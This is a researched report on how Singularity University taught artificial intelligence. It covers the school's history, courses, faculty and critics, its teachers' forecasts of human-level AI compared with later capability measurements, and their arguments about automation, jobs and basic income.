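# How Singularity University taught artificial intelligence

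## The school, its courses and the people who taught AI

Singularity University is a Californian school that has taught executives about fast-improving technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). In its early years, it also taught these subjects to summer classes of graduate students. It is not an accredited university and grants no degrees. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes books about the future, and Peter Diamandis, a space entrepreneur, founded it in 2008. Its first students arrived in June 2009. The school now trades as Singularity.

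### Founding, name and legal form

The idea came from Diamandis. In 1987 he had helped to launch the International Space University, a summer school where people from many disciplines study everything to do with space. After reading Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he wanted a similar school for Kurzweil's ideas. He approached Kurzweil in late 2007, according to Popular Science's *Greetings From Future Camp* (2009), whose reporter visited the campus twice during the first summer. The school's own account, in Singularity's *Education for exponential times*, places this approach at a dinner in 2008. The school's launch press release, published as SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009), dated its founding to 20 September 2008 and named Google as its first corporate founder. The school leased space in the research park at Ames, a NASA centre in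 Mountain View. Pete Worden, the director of Ames, was one of the founders.

"The singularity" is Kurzweil's term for a period, beginning in about 2045 by his estimate, when machine intelligence will transform human life in ways no one can predict. He expects computers to match human intelligence by 2029. The founders knew the word would put some people off. Robert Richards, another co-founder, told Popular Science that they had considered the risk of the school becoming known as "the Church of Ray". Salim Ismail, the first executive director, admitted that he had not read any of Kurzweil's books when he took the job. The magazine's reporter concluded that the Kurzweil connection was mainly a marketing tool for attracting attention and good teachers, and found the students more interested in starting businesses than in the computers of 2045.

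The school began as a nonprofit. In 2013 a for-profit company, Singularity Education Group, took over its name and work. The company is a benefit corporation, whose directors must legally consider a public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. In 2019 it moved its headquarters from the NASA park to Santa Clara.

### Exponential technology and the ten tracks

The school built its teaching around what it calls exponential technologies. Neil Jacobstein, then co-chair of the AI teaching, described them in an interview with High (2016), *Artificial Intelligence Chair At Singularity University On How AI Will Augment Human*, as technologies whose price performance increases every 18 to 24 months. Price performance is how much computing or other output a given sum buys, and the school means that it doubles in that time.

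Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in improvement. A technology that doubles every 24 months improves 32-fold in ten years. At 18 months the gain is about 100-fold, and at 12 months it is 1,024-fold. In its outline for a one-day company course on AI, Singularity now uses the 12-month figure, with power or speed doubling, or cost halving, each year. An example from Kurzweil is closer to Jacobstein's range. He told Popular Science that a 2009 mobile phone offered a billion times more computation per dollar than the computers he had shared as a student at MIT. That is about 30 doublings in some 40 years, or one every 16 months. All of these figures measure the cost of computing, and the definition doesn't specify how quickly cheaper computing leads to more capable AI.

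The launch press release listed ten fields of study, which the school called tracks. AI shared a track with robotics and cognitive computing. Four others covered computers and their networks, biotechnology, nanotechnology, and medicine and neuroscience. One track covered energy and ecology, and another covered space and physics. The remaining three covered forecasting, law and public policy, and the financing and founding of companies.

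Some of these subjects, such as law and finance, are not exponential technologies. The founders taught AI alongside them because they expected the largest effects where fields met. In the press release, Ismail said the real opportunities were where the technologies converge, and the computer scientist Larry Smarr expected "extraordinary opportunities" from faster computers and networks in combination with AI and nanotechnology. Seven years later, Jacobstein told High that biology had become an information science and so was now improving exponentially too. On this view, AI students needed to learn some medicine and energy, and vice versa.

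### Two audiences

From the start, the school ran a long summer course called the Graduate Studies Program and a short Executive Program for business leaders. An archived copy of Wikipedia's *Singularity University*, from about 2012, covers the years between the launch and Jacobstein's interview. Singularity advertises the current executive course on its site.

| Course | Length | Class size | Fee | Account |
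|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, 2009 | 9 weeks | 40 | $25,000 | Popular Science |
| Summer, about 2012 | 10 weeks | 80 | $25,000 | Wikipedia |
| Summer, 2016 | 9 weeks | about 80 | sponsors contributed | High |
| Executive, about 2012 | 10 days | 40 | $15,000 | Wikipedia |
| Executive, 2016 | about 5 days | 80 to 100 | not stated | High |
| Executive, May 2027 | 5 days | up to 120 | $15,900 | Singularity |

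The summer course was hard to get into. Some 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in 2009, and 1,600 for the 80 places in 2010. About two dozen of the first class had scholarships. The students came from 13 countries, and Taipei Times (2009) found that their fields included medicine, physics, computing and law. By 2016 many had won their seat in a national contest, and Jacobstein told High that they "cannot buy their way in". Executives could more or less buy their way in, and every seat has the same list price. They still have to apply, and Singularity says that an admissions committee reviews each application with the aim of a balanced class.

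That price has barely changed, though the course is now shorter. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes the early executive course as nine days long and costing $15,000. Wikipedia gives the same price but says it lasted ten days. On either count, a day of teaching now costs about twice as much, before adjusting for inflation. A full class of 120 at list price brings in $1.9 million, compared with $600,000 for a class of 40 in the early years.

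### How much time AI had

The founders divided the first summer into thirds, with no tests or papers. For the first three weeks, students attended ten hours of lectures a day on all the main fields. In the middle third they followed particular tracks, and in the last third they worked in four teams, each on a project that could affect a billion people within ten years.

If the school had divided three five-day weeks of lectures evenly, AI, robotics and cognitive computing would have had about 15 hours in total. A one-semester university course in AI alone usually has around 40.

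The Popular Science reporter described one day in July 2009, during the fourth week. Ten students spent the morning over the Bay Area in a zeppelin, looking at cloud formations and learning how a small aerospace business operates. In the afternoon they attended a forecasting workshop with Melanie Swan, a hedge-fund manager, who told them that a full simulation of the human brain should be possible by 2018. Elsewhere on campus, a team that included a Canadian AI entrepreneur was planning a car-sharing company, which later became Getaround. In one weekend the team had built a phone application that could find and unlock cars. That day, AI came up only in Swan's forecast and in one student's background.

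### The teachers

Each track had one or more chairs, the people most clearly responsible for what the school taught. Wikipedia lists Jacobstein and Raj Reddy as chairs of AI and robotics, and John Gage and Brad Templeton as chairs of networks and computing.

Jacobstein had worked in the AI business as chief executive of Teknowledge, a company founded in the early 1980s that became known for expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers have drawn from human specialists. According to his Aspen Institute biography, he also interned in computer scientist Alan Kay's group at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and consulted on AI projects for DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), NASA, Ford and Boeing. He has chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a nanotechnology organisation, since 1992, which made him a natural choice for a school that wanted to mix its fields.

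Neil Jacobstein's biographies disagree about his position. INKtalks' *Neil Jacobstein* says he was president of the school from October 2010 to October 2011, and then director of executive academics and co-chair of the AI track. He was still co-chair in March 2015, when Keay (2015) introduced an interview with him in *Neil Jacobstein Discusses Future of Jobs, Universal Basic Income*, and in June 2016. OpenExO's *Neil Jacobstein*, an undated speaker's profile, lists him as the current chair. The Aspen biography describes him as a former chair who is still on the faculty, and it dates from 2022 or later because it mentions a Stanford appointment that ended that year. Most likely, he led the track through the mid-2010s and gave it up sometime before the Aspen biography was written, and OpenExO never updated its page.

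Reddy, the senior scientist of the pair, pioneered speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University and was the founding director of its Robotics Institute. He shared the 1994 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Templeton was an internet entrepreneur. Kinnernet Europe's *Brad Templeton* credits him with founding ClariNet, which it calls the first dot-com, and with advising Waymo, Google's self-driving car company. He is also chairman emeritus of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. The same profile refers to his time as chair for computing in the past tense.

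Jeremy Howard taught data science but is not on the Wikipedia list. He had been president of Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning contests. Machine learning software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by people, so his background was nearly the opposite of Teknowledge's.

Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, is listed under "other faculty members and advisors", along with Sebastian Thrun, who led Google's early work on self-driving cars, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the self-help writer Tim Ferriss. That heading could include both people who lectured every year and people who only lent their names. Guests also came for single sessions, including Adam Cheyer, a co-founder of Siri, who lectured on AI assistants. The school could truthfully advertise many prominent names in AI, but a student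 would have had regular contact with only a few of them.

### Was it too shallow, or too commercial?

Critics objected to the school before classes began. Gibson (2009), in *The School of Future Knocks*, quoted the technology analyst Peter Glaskowsky, who predicted "a painful muddle of science and science fiction". Gelles (2009), in *A crash course in emerging technologies*, called the school "pseudo-academic". Both wrote in the spring of 2009, so the critics were judging the plan and Kurzweil.

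Jamais Cascio, a futurist writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in 2010, had talked to people who attended, many of whom had enjoyed it. He complained that the curriculum dwelt on the spectacular and left out dead ends, bugs and failures, which students need to know about to judge whether a forecast is plausible. He also reported that the economics teaching was about raising money and the policy teaching was about avoiding regulation. Swan's workshop supports his point about forecasts. The simulated human brain forecast for 2018 did not appear, and nobody in the room seems to have asked why anyone should expect it. The final presentations are evidence against his criticism, because audience members pressed a team that proposed to print concrete houses on sewers, water supply and an optimistic budget.

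The school responded that depth was available elsewhere. Diamandis complained to Popular Science of graduate students who spend years on one ion channel in one neuron, and Richards wanted to "bring in virtuosos and make them generalists". Ismail promised Gibson "the science, not the science fiction". The argument has some merit for the first class. Most of its students already had a specialism, often at doctoral level, and could add breadth to it, with lecturers who had built the things they talked about. The argument is much weaker for an executive with no technical training who leaves within a week.

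A former insider later accused the school of commercialism. Vivek Wadhwa, an entrepreneur and academic, visited in October 2010 and wrote in TechCrunch's *Maybe There is Hope for Silicon Valley (and the World) After All* (2010) that "blown away" would understate his reaction. He then ran the faculty until 2013. But he told McBride (2018), for the Bloomberg Businessweek investigation *Future U Has A Dark Past*, that the school had "lost its soul" and become "a moneymaking corporation". McBride reported that Google had withdrawn funding in 2017, and that the school had then suspended the summer course and dismissed 14 of about 170 staff. She also reported allegations of sexual assault, theft and discrimination.

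Rob Nail, the chief executive, disputed the sequence of events in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (2018). He wrote that the school had decided to postpone and redesign the summer course months before Google acted, that Google had reduced its support for that course but kept supporting another programme, and that many of the accusations concerned the earlier nonprofit. He also promised a relaunch. He left in November 2019 amid further staff cuts, according to a Bloomberg story excerpted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*.

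Whoever moved first, the result favours Wadhwa. Singularity's 2026 programmes no longer include the graduate summer course, which people could not buy their way into. The school still offers courses for paying leaders, and its programmes now include Abundance360, the seminar business that Diamandis had started separately and that the school was considering buying when McBride wrote.

### The AI courses of 2025 and 2026

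Singularity lists 25 sample sessions from the latest class of its executive course, and five are mainly about AI. Kellie Nuttall, formerly an AI leader at the consultancy Deloitte Australia, gives the introduction. A workshop covers the progression from generative tools, which produce text and images, to autonomous systems. Alix Rübsaam, a philosopher and the school's head of research, has participants build an AI and then identify how it differs from what they intended. Nichol Bradford, a former games executive, teaches the use of AI in teams, and Nail has returned to teach a session on jobs. These instructors advise on AI or study its effects, so they are a different kind of teacher from Reddy or Norvig.

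In mid-2026, Singularity showed an earlier sample of sessions that included "Ethics and Safety for an Exponential Age" with Nell Watson, on keeping humans in control of more autonomous systems. The newer list has no session of that name, but the school changes its sessions with every class, so the absence may mean little.

Companies can buy AI teaching separately. Singularity offers custom programmes with "AI readiness" as one possible aim, and the one-day course has lectures in the morning and a strategy exercise in the afternoon. The course is about the speed of change, but its description still presents ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2, both from 2022, as examples of the tools that emerge daily.

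Singularity ran a three-day Future of AI Program for individuals in May 2024. According to its *SU Future of AI brochure 2024* (2024), the roboticist Hod Lipson had 75 minutes on the first morning to explain the state of the field. Kurzweil was also a speaker. Singularity's *Discover how AI will impact your business* listed the recordings, 14 videos totaling a little over nine hours, for $499. Singularity also advertised an "AI Bootcamp 2025" for executives. In 2026, however, its three-day course on a single technology is about biotechnology, and its online catalogue consists of an introduction to exponential thinking for $99, a biotechnology course for $199 and a course on raising money for $499.

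## What students were told about human-level AI

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. When the summer course ran, teachers could only show students narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading scans. They gave different accounts of how far off human-level AI and superintelligence were. Kurzweil named a year, while Adam Cheyer, the Siri co-founder who lectured there in 2009, warned that the problem was hard. Jacobstein focused on what narrow AI could already do.

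Human-level AI took up less of the teaching than the school's name suggests. Wired UK wrote in 2013 that the school did not teach the singularity, which fits what the Popular Science reporter had found among the first students. Kurzweil made his case for human-level AI most fully in books, essays and interviews for the general public.

### Kurzweil's case for 2029

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil complained that most long-range forecasters take an "intuitive linear" view and assume that progress will continue at its present rate. He preferred a "historical exponential" view, in which the rate itself keeps rising. On that basis he expected the 21st century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, compared with the 100 years a linear forecaster would expect.

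Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI depended on two trends. Computing that matched the brain's capacity had to become cheap, and brain research had to show how the brain uses that capacity. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the book that had inspired Diamandis, he put the requirement at about 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020. He argued that brain scanning was also improving exponentially, so engineers would have good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, a few years before 2029, his date for human-level AI.

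In 2017, Ray Kurzweil still predicted the same date when he answered an IEEE Spectrum survey, *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, as the school's co-founder and chancellor. He said that by 2029 computers would match and then quickly exceed people "in the areas where humans are still superior today".

This forecast has two strengths. Anyone can check it, which is rare in the field. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reviewed predictions going back to the 1950s and cited Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 as an example that could be tested without rewording. To pass, a computer must convince a judge in a text conversation that it is a person. The hardware trend also has a good record. Armstrong and Sotala asked what would have had to be different in history for Moore's law, the steady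 growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to fail. They concluded that the trend depended mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes.

### Cheyer's warning

Zaid heard Cheyer's lecture at the school in 2009 and took from it that "AGI is hard" but that systems with common-sense knowledge were 5 to 15 years away.

Common sense is largely knowledge that people don't write down because everyone has it, such as the fact that a person leaving a restaurant has probably eaten. Siri shows why an engineer might single out common sense. The first version, an iPhone app released in 2010, could book a table or call a taxi because its makers had connected it to services for those jobs and described each job to it in advance. Every new kind of request needed more of this work. If assistants improve this way, adding narrow skills never produces general intelligence, because programmers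 must keep supplying the background knowledge that all the skills share.

Cheyer's position differs from Kurzweil's in substance as well as mood. He treats human-level AI as a set of unsolved problems and gives a range of years for one of them.

### Jacobstein's argument, step by step

Jacobstein told a public audience in 2014 that narrow AI was already useful and that superintelligence was still out of reach. He began his argument with the human brain's defects in speed, memory and bandwidth, and its biases. The underlying facts are not disputed. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip switches billions of times. People can hold only a handful of items in mind at once, and they take in and give out information at the pace of reading and speech. Psychologists have also catalogued many errors of judgement that people make repeatedly.

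He then presented Watson, the IBM program that had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as an aid to human thought. A program that can search millions of pages makes up for people's limited memory and slow reading, and a person still decides what to do with the answer. Using AI to extend what people can do instead of replacing them is called augmentation.

In the last and much bolder step, Jacobstein described a route to superintelligence. The neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles most language and reasoning, has to fit inside a skull, but engineers who rebuilt it in silicon could make it any size. He also discussed safeguards.

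The first two steps don't depend on the third. A company could adopt Watson whether or not anyone ever built an artificial neocortex, which made the argument practical for an audience of managers. The third step also assumes that engineers can learn enough about the neocortex to copy it and that a bigger copy would think better. The second assumption is doubtful even among animals, since by some counts long-finned pilot whales have more neurons in the neocortex than people do. Watson also turned out to be a poor example. IBM marketed it heavily to hospitals but sold much of that business in 2022.

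In 2017 Jacobstein gave new examples at the school's three-day Exponential Manufacturing Summit in Boston. *Neil Jacobstein on the Latest in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a report on the technology blog 33rd Square, summarises the talk. He said that "an emerging symbiosis between human intelligence and machine intelligence" was behind most AI start-ups and laboratories. One of his examples was Libratus, a program that plays Texas Hold'em poker. It is an odd example of symbiosis, because it had become famous that January for beating four professionals. CogSketch, a computer model from Northwestern University, was a better example. It solves Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning with visual patterns, at the level of human test-takers. Ken Forbus, one of its makers, argued that most vision research labelled what was in a scene but did not address reasoning about it.

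In the same talk, Jacobstein listed seven drivers of AI's effect on the world: capital, algorithms, hardware, data, talent, applications and responsibility. He illustrated hardware, the driver that the school's doubling times describe, with the Tensor Processing Unit, a chip Google designed for neural networks. He had also looked for patterns in more than 360 applications of AI and found that the gain was "not just better, faster, cheaper, it's different".

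In a 2019 talk he used AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar, both from Google DeepMind, as examples, where in 2014 he had used Watson and chips modelled on the brain. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and beat an earlier version that had defeated a world champion. AlphaStar beat professional players at StarCraft II, a video game in which players act in real time and cannot see the whole map. It studied human games first, then improved by playing against copies of itself. Both systems are still narrow AI, but they fit the idea of augmentation less well than Watson did because they outplay people and don't need a human partner. They also draw little on brain research. By 2019, the best evidence available to the school's AI chair came from machines that learned by trial and error, rather than machines that stored human knowledge or imitated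 neurons in hardware.

### From cheaper computing to a date

Jacobstein quoted High a doubling time of 18 to 24 months. Over the 20 years from the first summer class to 2029, Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, a technology that doubles every 18 months would improve about 10,000-fold, and one that doubles every 24 months would improve about 1,000-fold. The two ends of Jacobstein's range therefore differ tenfold by 2029.

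The faster figure has some independent support. Jürgen Schmidhuber, the scientific director of a Swiss AI laboratory, told IEEE Spectrum that computing gets roughly ten times cheaper every five years, so the computing a dollar buys doubles about every 18 months. He said the trend had held for 75 years, since Konrad Zuse's first program-controlled computer, even though Moore's law had recently broken.

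To turn a growth rate into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how much computing a brain does, which nobody knows. In the same survey, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, estimated 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for the cortex. Schmidhuber's ceiling of 10³⁰ for all ten billion human brains together allows up to 10²⁰ for each. Crossing Bostrom's hundredfold range takes 6.6 doublings, or 10 years at the school's faster rate and 13 at the slower. Going from his lowest figure to Schmidhuber's ceiling takes 20 to 27 years. A student who accepted everything the school taught about exponential growth could still have moved the date by two decades by choosing a different estimate of the brain's computing.

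Human-level AI needs the right software as well as a powerful enough computer. Bostrom said that advances in algorithms were harder to predict than hardware, though he thought human-level AI within "a small number of decades" was credible. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished between grind and insight. Grind is a lot of work of a known kind, and people forecast it fairly well. Their extreme example is Moore's law, where the efforts of thousands of engineers average out to a smooth curve. Insight is a new idea, and they compared predicting when one will come to predicting when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Arguing from Moore's law to AI treats the whole problem as grind. They wrote that this argument is valid only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is needed, a step that is often missing.

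Kurzweil answered that brain research would supply the insight on its own schedule. That makes his argument better than one based on computing power alone, but it also makes the date depend on a second forecast, about neuroscience, which had no record comparable to Moore's law. Armstrong and Sotala observed that the main evidence for Kurzweil's wider law of progress was his own expertise.

### What the sceptics said

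Several of the people IEEE Spectrum surveyed in 2017 thought Kurzweil was wrong by a wide margin. Robin Hanson, an economist, expected computers to match the brain within a century or so if engineers copied whole brains into software, and in two to four centuries if they did not. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, expected machines to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people in 20 to 50 years. He said the techniques of the time were too weak for the hard problems of language and common sense. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of Watson, which was Jacobstein's main example, said that a human brain was fundamentally different from a computer champion at chess, *Jeopardy!* or Go.

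The roboticist Rodney Brooks was the most dismissive. He changed the question to ask about machines recognisably as intelligent *and as conscious* as humans, and said they would take "well over 100 years". Machines as intelligent as dogs would take perhaps 50 to 100. Kurzweil had made no prediction about consciousness in his answer, so both men could turn out to be right.

These disagreements are typical. Armstrong and Sotala worked from a database of 257 predictions about AI, compiled by researchers at the Singularity Institute, a separate organisation from the school. Only 95 of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI, 62 of them from experts and 33 from non-experts. Experts often differed by 50 years. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that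 had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise had improved the predictions. They explained that experts get good at judgements when they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody had ever seen a human-level AI arrive.

They also tested the common jibe that forecasters predict human-level AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and the data did not support it. Of 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

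In 2005, Kurzweil forecast human-level AI for 2029. That was 24 years away, within the range that forecasters often choose, which is a reason to distrust it. In his favour, he has not changed the date, whereas a forecaster who always expects AI in 20 years would now be predicting 2046.

### Which route worked

Large neural networks trained on data produced the advances of the past decade. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review, explains how the networks behind chatbots learn. Engineers turn each word into a list of numbers and feed the sequence through layers of simple connected units, which have to supply the missing last word. Training on an enormous quantity of text adjusts the connections so that the right word becomes more likely. These networks are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in June 2017, the same month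 as the IEEE Spectrum survey.

The units are loosely modelled on neurons, so brain research deserves a little of the credit, but the engineers did not scan a neocortex and rebuild it. The European Union's Human Brain Project, the best-known attempt to simulate a human brain, ended in 2023 without a full simulation, and Melanie Swan's forecast of one by 2018 had already failed. Hanson had also expected brain copies to be the quicker way. The school's two leading voices on AI were both wrong on this point, Kurzweil about where the software would come from and Jacobstein about the silicon neocortex. Jacobstein's remark about size has held up better, because engineers did improve their networks by making them larger, and the networks did not have to fit inside a skull.

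His 2019 examples were a better guide than his 2014 ones. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaGo Zero, is now a standard part of training language models. It has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

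The common-sense systems Cheyer predicted arrived roughly when he expected. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, 13 years after his lecture, and could handle everyday situations that no programmer had described to it, using background knowledge it had learned from text. Marcus was right that the techniques of 2017 needed replacing, but the replacement differed from them less than he had suggested it might.

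### The dates in December 2026

| Forecast | Years it points to | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Swan, 2009: full simulation of a human brain | 2018 | Missed |
| Cheyer, 2009: common-sense knowledge systems | 2014 to 2024 | Broadly met |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2017: human-level AI | 2029 | Three years left |
| Marcus, 2017: reading and reasoning as fluently as people | 2037 to 2067 | Looks too slow |
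| Hanson, 2017: computers as capable as the brain | about 2117, or 2217 to 2417 without brain copies | Looks much too slow |
| Brooks, 2017: machines as intelligent and conscious as people | well after 2117 | Open, because of consciousness |

Chatbots have already passed short versions of the Turing test, so Kurzweil's forecast has nearly been met in its weaker form. The stronger form is that machines will match people at everything people still do better, and judging progress toward that requires a measure of the remaining gap.

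The most widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) found that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

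That is far faster than any rate in the school's arithmetic. In the 20 months between the two measurements, price performance at the school's rates would have roughly doubled, while the horizon grew about 27-fold, and on harder tasks. Cheaper computing can account for only a small part of this growth. Companies also spent much more on computing, and researchers found better ways to train models.

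Forecasters who followed the trend closely still worried that they had been too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software much too conservative. She also warned that the plausible range for that model was 5 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks to measure it well.

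ErnestScribbler (2026) later tested the chart in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong. Allowing for uncertainty in the human working times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A steady doubling of task length need not mean steady progress in ability, so it is also risky to predict a date by extending the trend.

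The chart also covers only programming and AI research, whereas AGI covers most of what a skilled person can do, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out. METR's November report added work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

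In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but when they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

Ramez Naam, who has taught energy at Singularity University, makes the strongest case against reading the chart as a countdown. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. He looked at the length of tasks AI can complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. For September, an extrapolation from METR's chart gave 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Some of the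 gap may come from the comparison itself. Naam acknowledges objections that the index behind the extrapolation is not ideal and that some of the companies' tasks were impossible. He also had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead.

The two measures give very different forecasts for 2029. If METR's horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach about 17 years of full-time work by the end of that year. The same growth from Naam's 12 minutes would give about six weeks, and he finds that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than the extrapolations. Kurzweil's date is plausible if skill at checkable tasks carries over to the rest of mental work, and too early if it does not. There are some signs that it does. Newsroom America reports that a year ago METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and that it now rates newer ones,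 such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar".

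## What students were told about jobs and self-driving cars

In his March 2015 interview with Keay, Jacobstein, the co-chair of the school's AI track, said that automation would probably outrun job creation in the short term, and that many of his colleagues were more optimistic. Howard, who taught data science, was at least as worried. Jacobstein made his argument to outside audiences in the interview and an essay, and Howard made his in talks. The school itself published descriptions of Templeton's sessions on self-driving cars.

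### Will new jobs replace the old ones?

The hopeful view is that displaced workers mainly need time and training. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and about 2% did in 2000, yet the country did not end up with mass unemployment. Machines made food cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, and supplying those things created work.

Jacobstein accepted part of this. In his essay *The Future of Work* (2015), written for a Stanford project, he expected new businesses to create many jobs. But in the longer term, he thought, AI might do many of those jobs better and more cheaply than people. A farmhand who moved to a factory did work that tractors couldn't. If AI can do the new work too, time and training protect displaced workers much less. He worried most about white-collar work and thought some AI researchers were understating the risk.

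He also argued that augmentation could reduce the demand for labour, because each person working with AI would produce more. Whether it does depends on how much more customers buy. Suppose one accountant with good software can do the work of five. If demand for accounting rises fivefold, all five keep their jobs. If it only doubles, three of them lose their jobs. Jacobstein's essay has no estimate of how much demand would rise, so it gives a reason for concern but not a forecast of job losses.

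### Howard's argument from examples

Howard made the technical case in a 2014 TEDxBrussels talk, *The wonderful and terrifying implications of computers that can learn*. Programmers used to spell out every step of a task, so computers could not do things that people do without knowing how, such as telling a tree from a pedestrian. That limit protected a great deal of work from automation, but machine learning removes it because engineers supply examples instead of steps.

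One of Howard's examples was Google's effort to map the exact position of every address in France, where its Street View cars had photographed the streets. In *Jobs For The Machines*, a 2014 talk at Davos, he said that people had circled a few hundred house numbers in the photographs and told the software to find more like them. He said the software then located every home and business in France in one hour, a job he thought might take a hundred people a year. In Brussels, he said the software took two hours and estimated that the same job would take dozens of people many years.

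Google's researchers had written in 2013 that they could read all their images of French street numbers in under an hour, so the Davos figure was right. However, their data included tens of millions of labelled street numbers, not a few hundred. The hour also excludes the time spent on labelling, training and driving.

Howard's other examples came from very different kinds of work, but he stressed that nearly all of them used deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. A team led by Geoffrey Hinton had used it to win a drug-discovery contest set by the company Merck in two weeks, though no one on the team had a background in chemistry or biology. Other networks recognised traffic signs about twice as accurately as people, or marked cancerous tissue about as well as pathologists.

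He then said that service work, which made up more than 80% of jobs in most rich countries, consisted of what computers had just learned to do. At Davos he added that 55% of American jobs were in information processing. He argued that people improve slowly, while deep learning improves with every increase in data and computing power, and he expected computer performance to rise off the top of his chart within five years. New jobs for data scientists would not make up for the losses, he said, because one man had built four of the systems he had just shown. He also did not expect things to settle down as they had after the Industrial Revolution, because better computers would help to build better ones.

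Some of his evidence was weak. He told the Davos audience that software was better than any expert at spotting dividing cells in breast tumours. Any two pathologists agreed half the time, while the software overlapped 60% with the joint verdict of a team of four. But each pathologist had helped to form that verdict, so each would probably agree with it more often than with a colleague. In Brussels he said that labour productivity had been flat or falling for 25 years, but in the United States it had risen by more than half in that time. He was much closer to the truth at Davos, where he said that productivity kept rising while median income stayed flat.

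The bigger problem is treating the automation of tasks as the automation of jobs. A 2016 NZ Herald article based on an interview with Templeton made the same mistake when it reported that McKinsey had found existing technology could automate 45% of American jobs. The figure was for work activities, and McKinsey thought fewer than 5% of occupations could be automated entirely. Howard understood the distinction. MIT IDE's *Machine Learning's Next Steps* (2014), a report on a seminar he gave at MIT, records that he expected the best diagnoses to come from people and machines together. Radiology has gone that way so far. American programmes offered a record number of training places for radiologists in 2025, despite a decade of software that reads scans.

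But people can still lose jobs when humans and computers work together. In Brussels, Howard showed one person and a computer sorting 1.5 million photographs of cars, and presented it as an example of a computer not replacing a human. He then said the process did in 15 minutes what had taken five or six people about seven years.

### Jacobstein's remedy

At MIT, Howard called for policy discussions about "basic living wages and technological unemployment". Jacobstein proposed a basic income, a regular payment from the state that covers a person's minimum needs. Most advocates want everyone to receive it, but his essay discusses a minimum for people without jobs.

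Jacobstein said a job provides three things: money, an incentive to contribute, and self-esteem and community. A basic income replaces only the money. For the rest, he wanted society to put more value on work such as caring for children and old people, looking after the environment and maintaining cities. Some wealthy people worried that payments would deprive the poor of self-esteem, and he replied that feeding unemployed people's children came first. He saw taxation as a more practical obstacle, because voters disliked the rates they already paid and companies could move offshore.

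He wrote that exponential technologies would create so much wealth that a minimum income for people without jobs "could be considered a round-off error". He gave no figures, but official ones for 2015 allow a rough test. The federal poverty line for a person living alone was $11,770 a year, and American gross domestic product (GDP) was about $18.2 trillion. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 8.3 million unemployed people, so paying each of them the poverty line would have cost $98 billion, or 0.5% of GDP.

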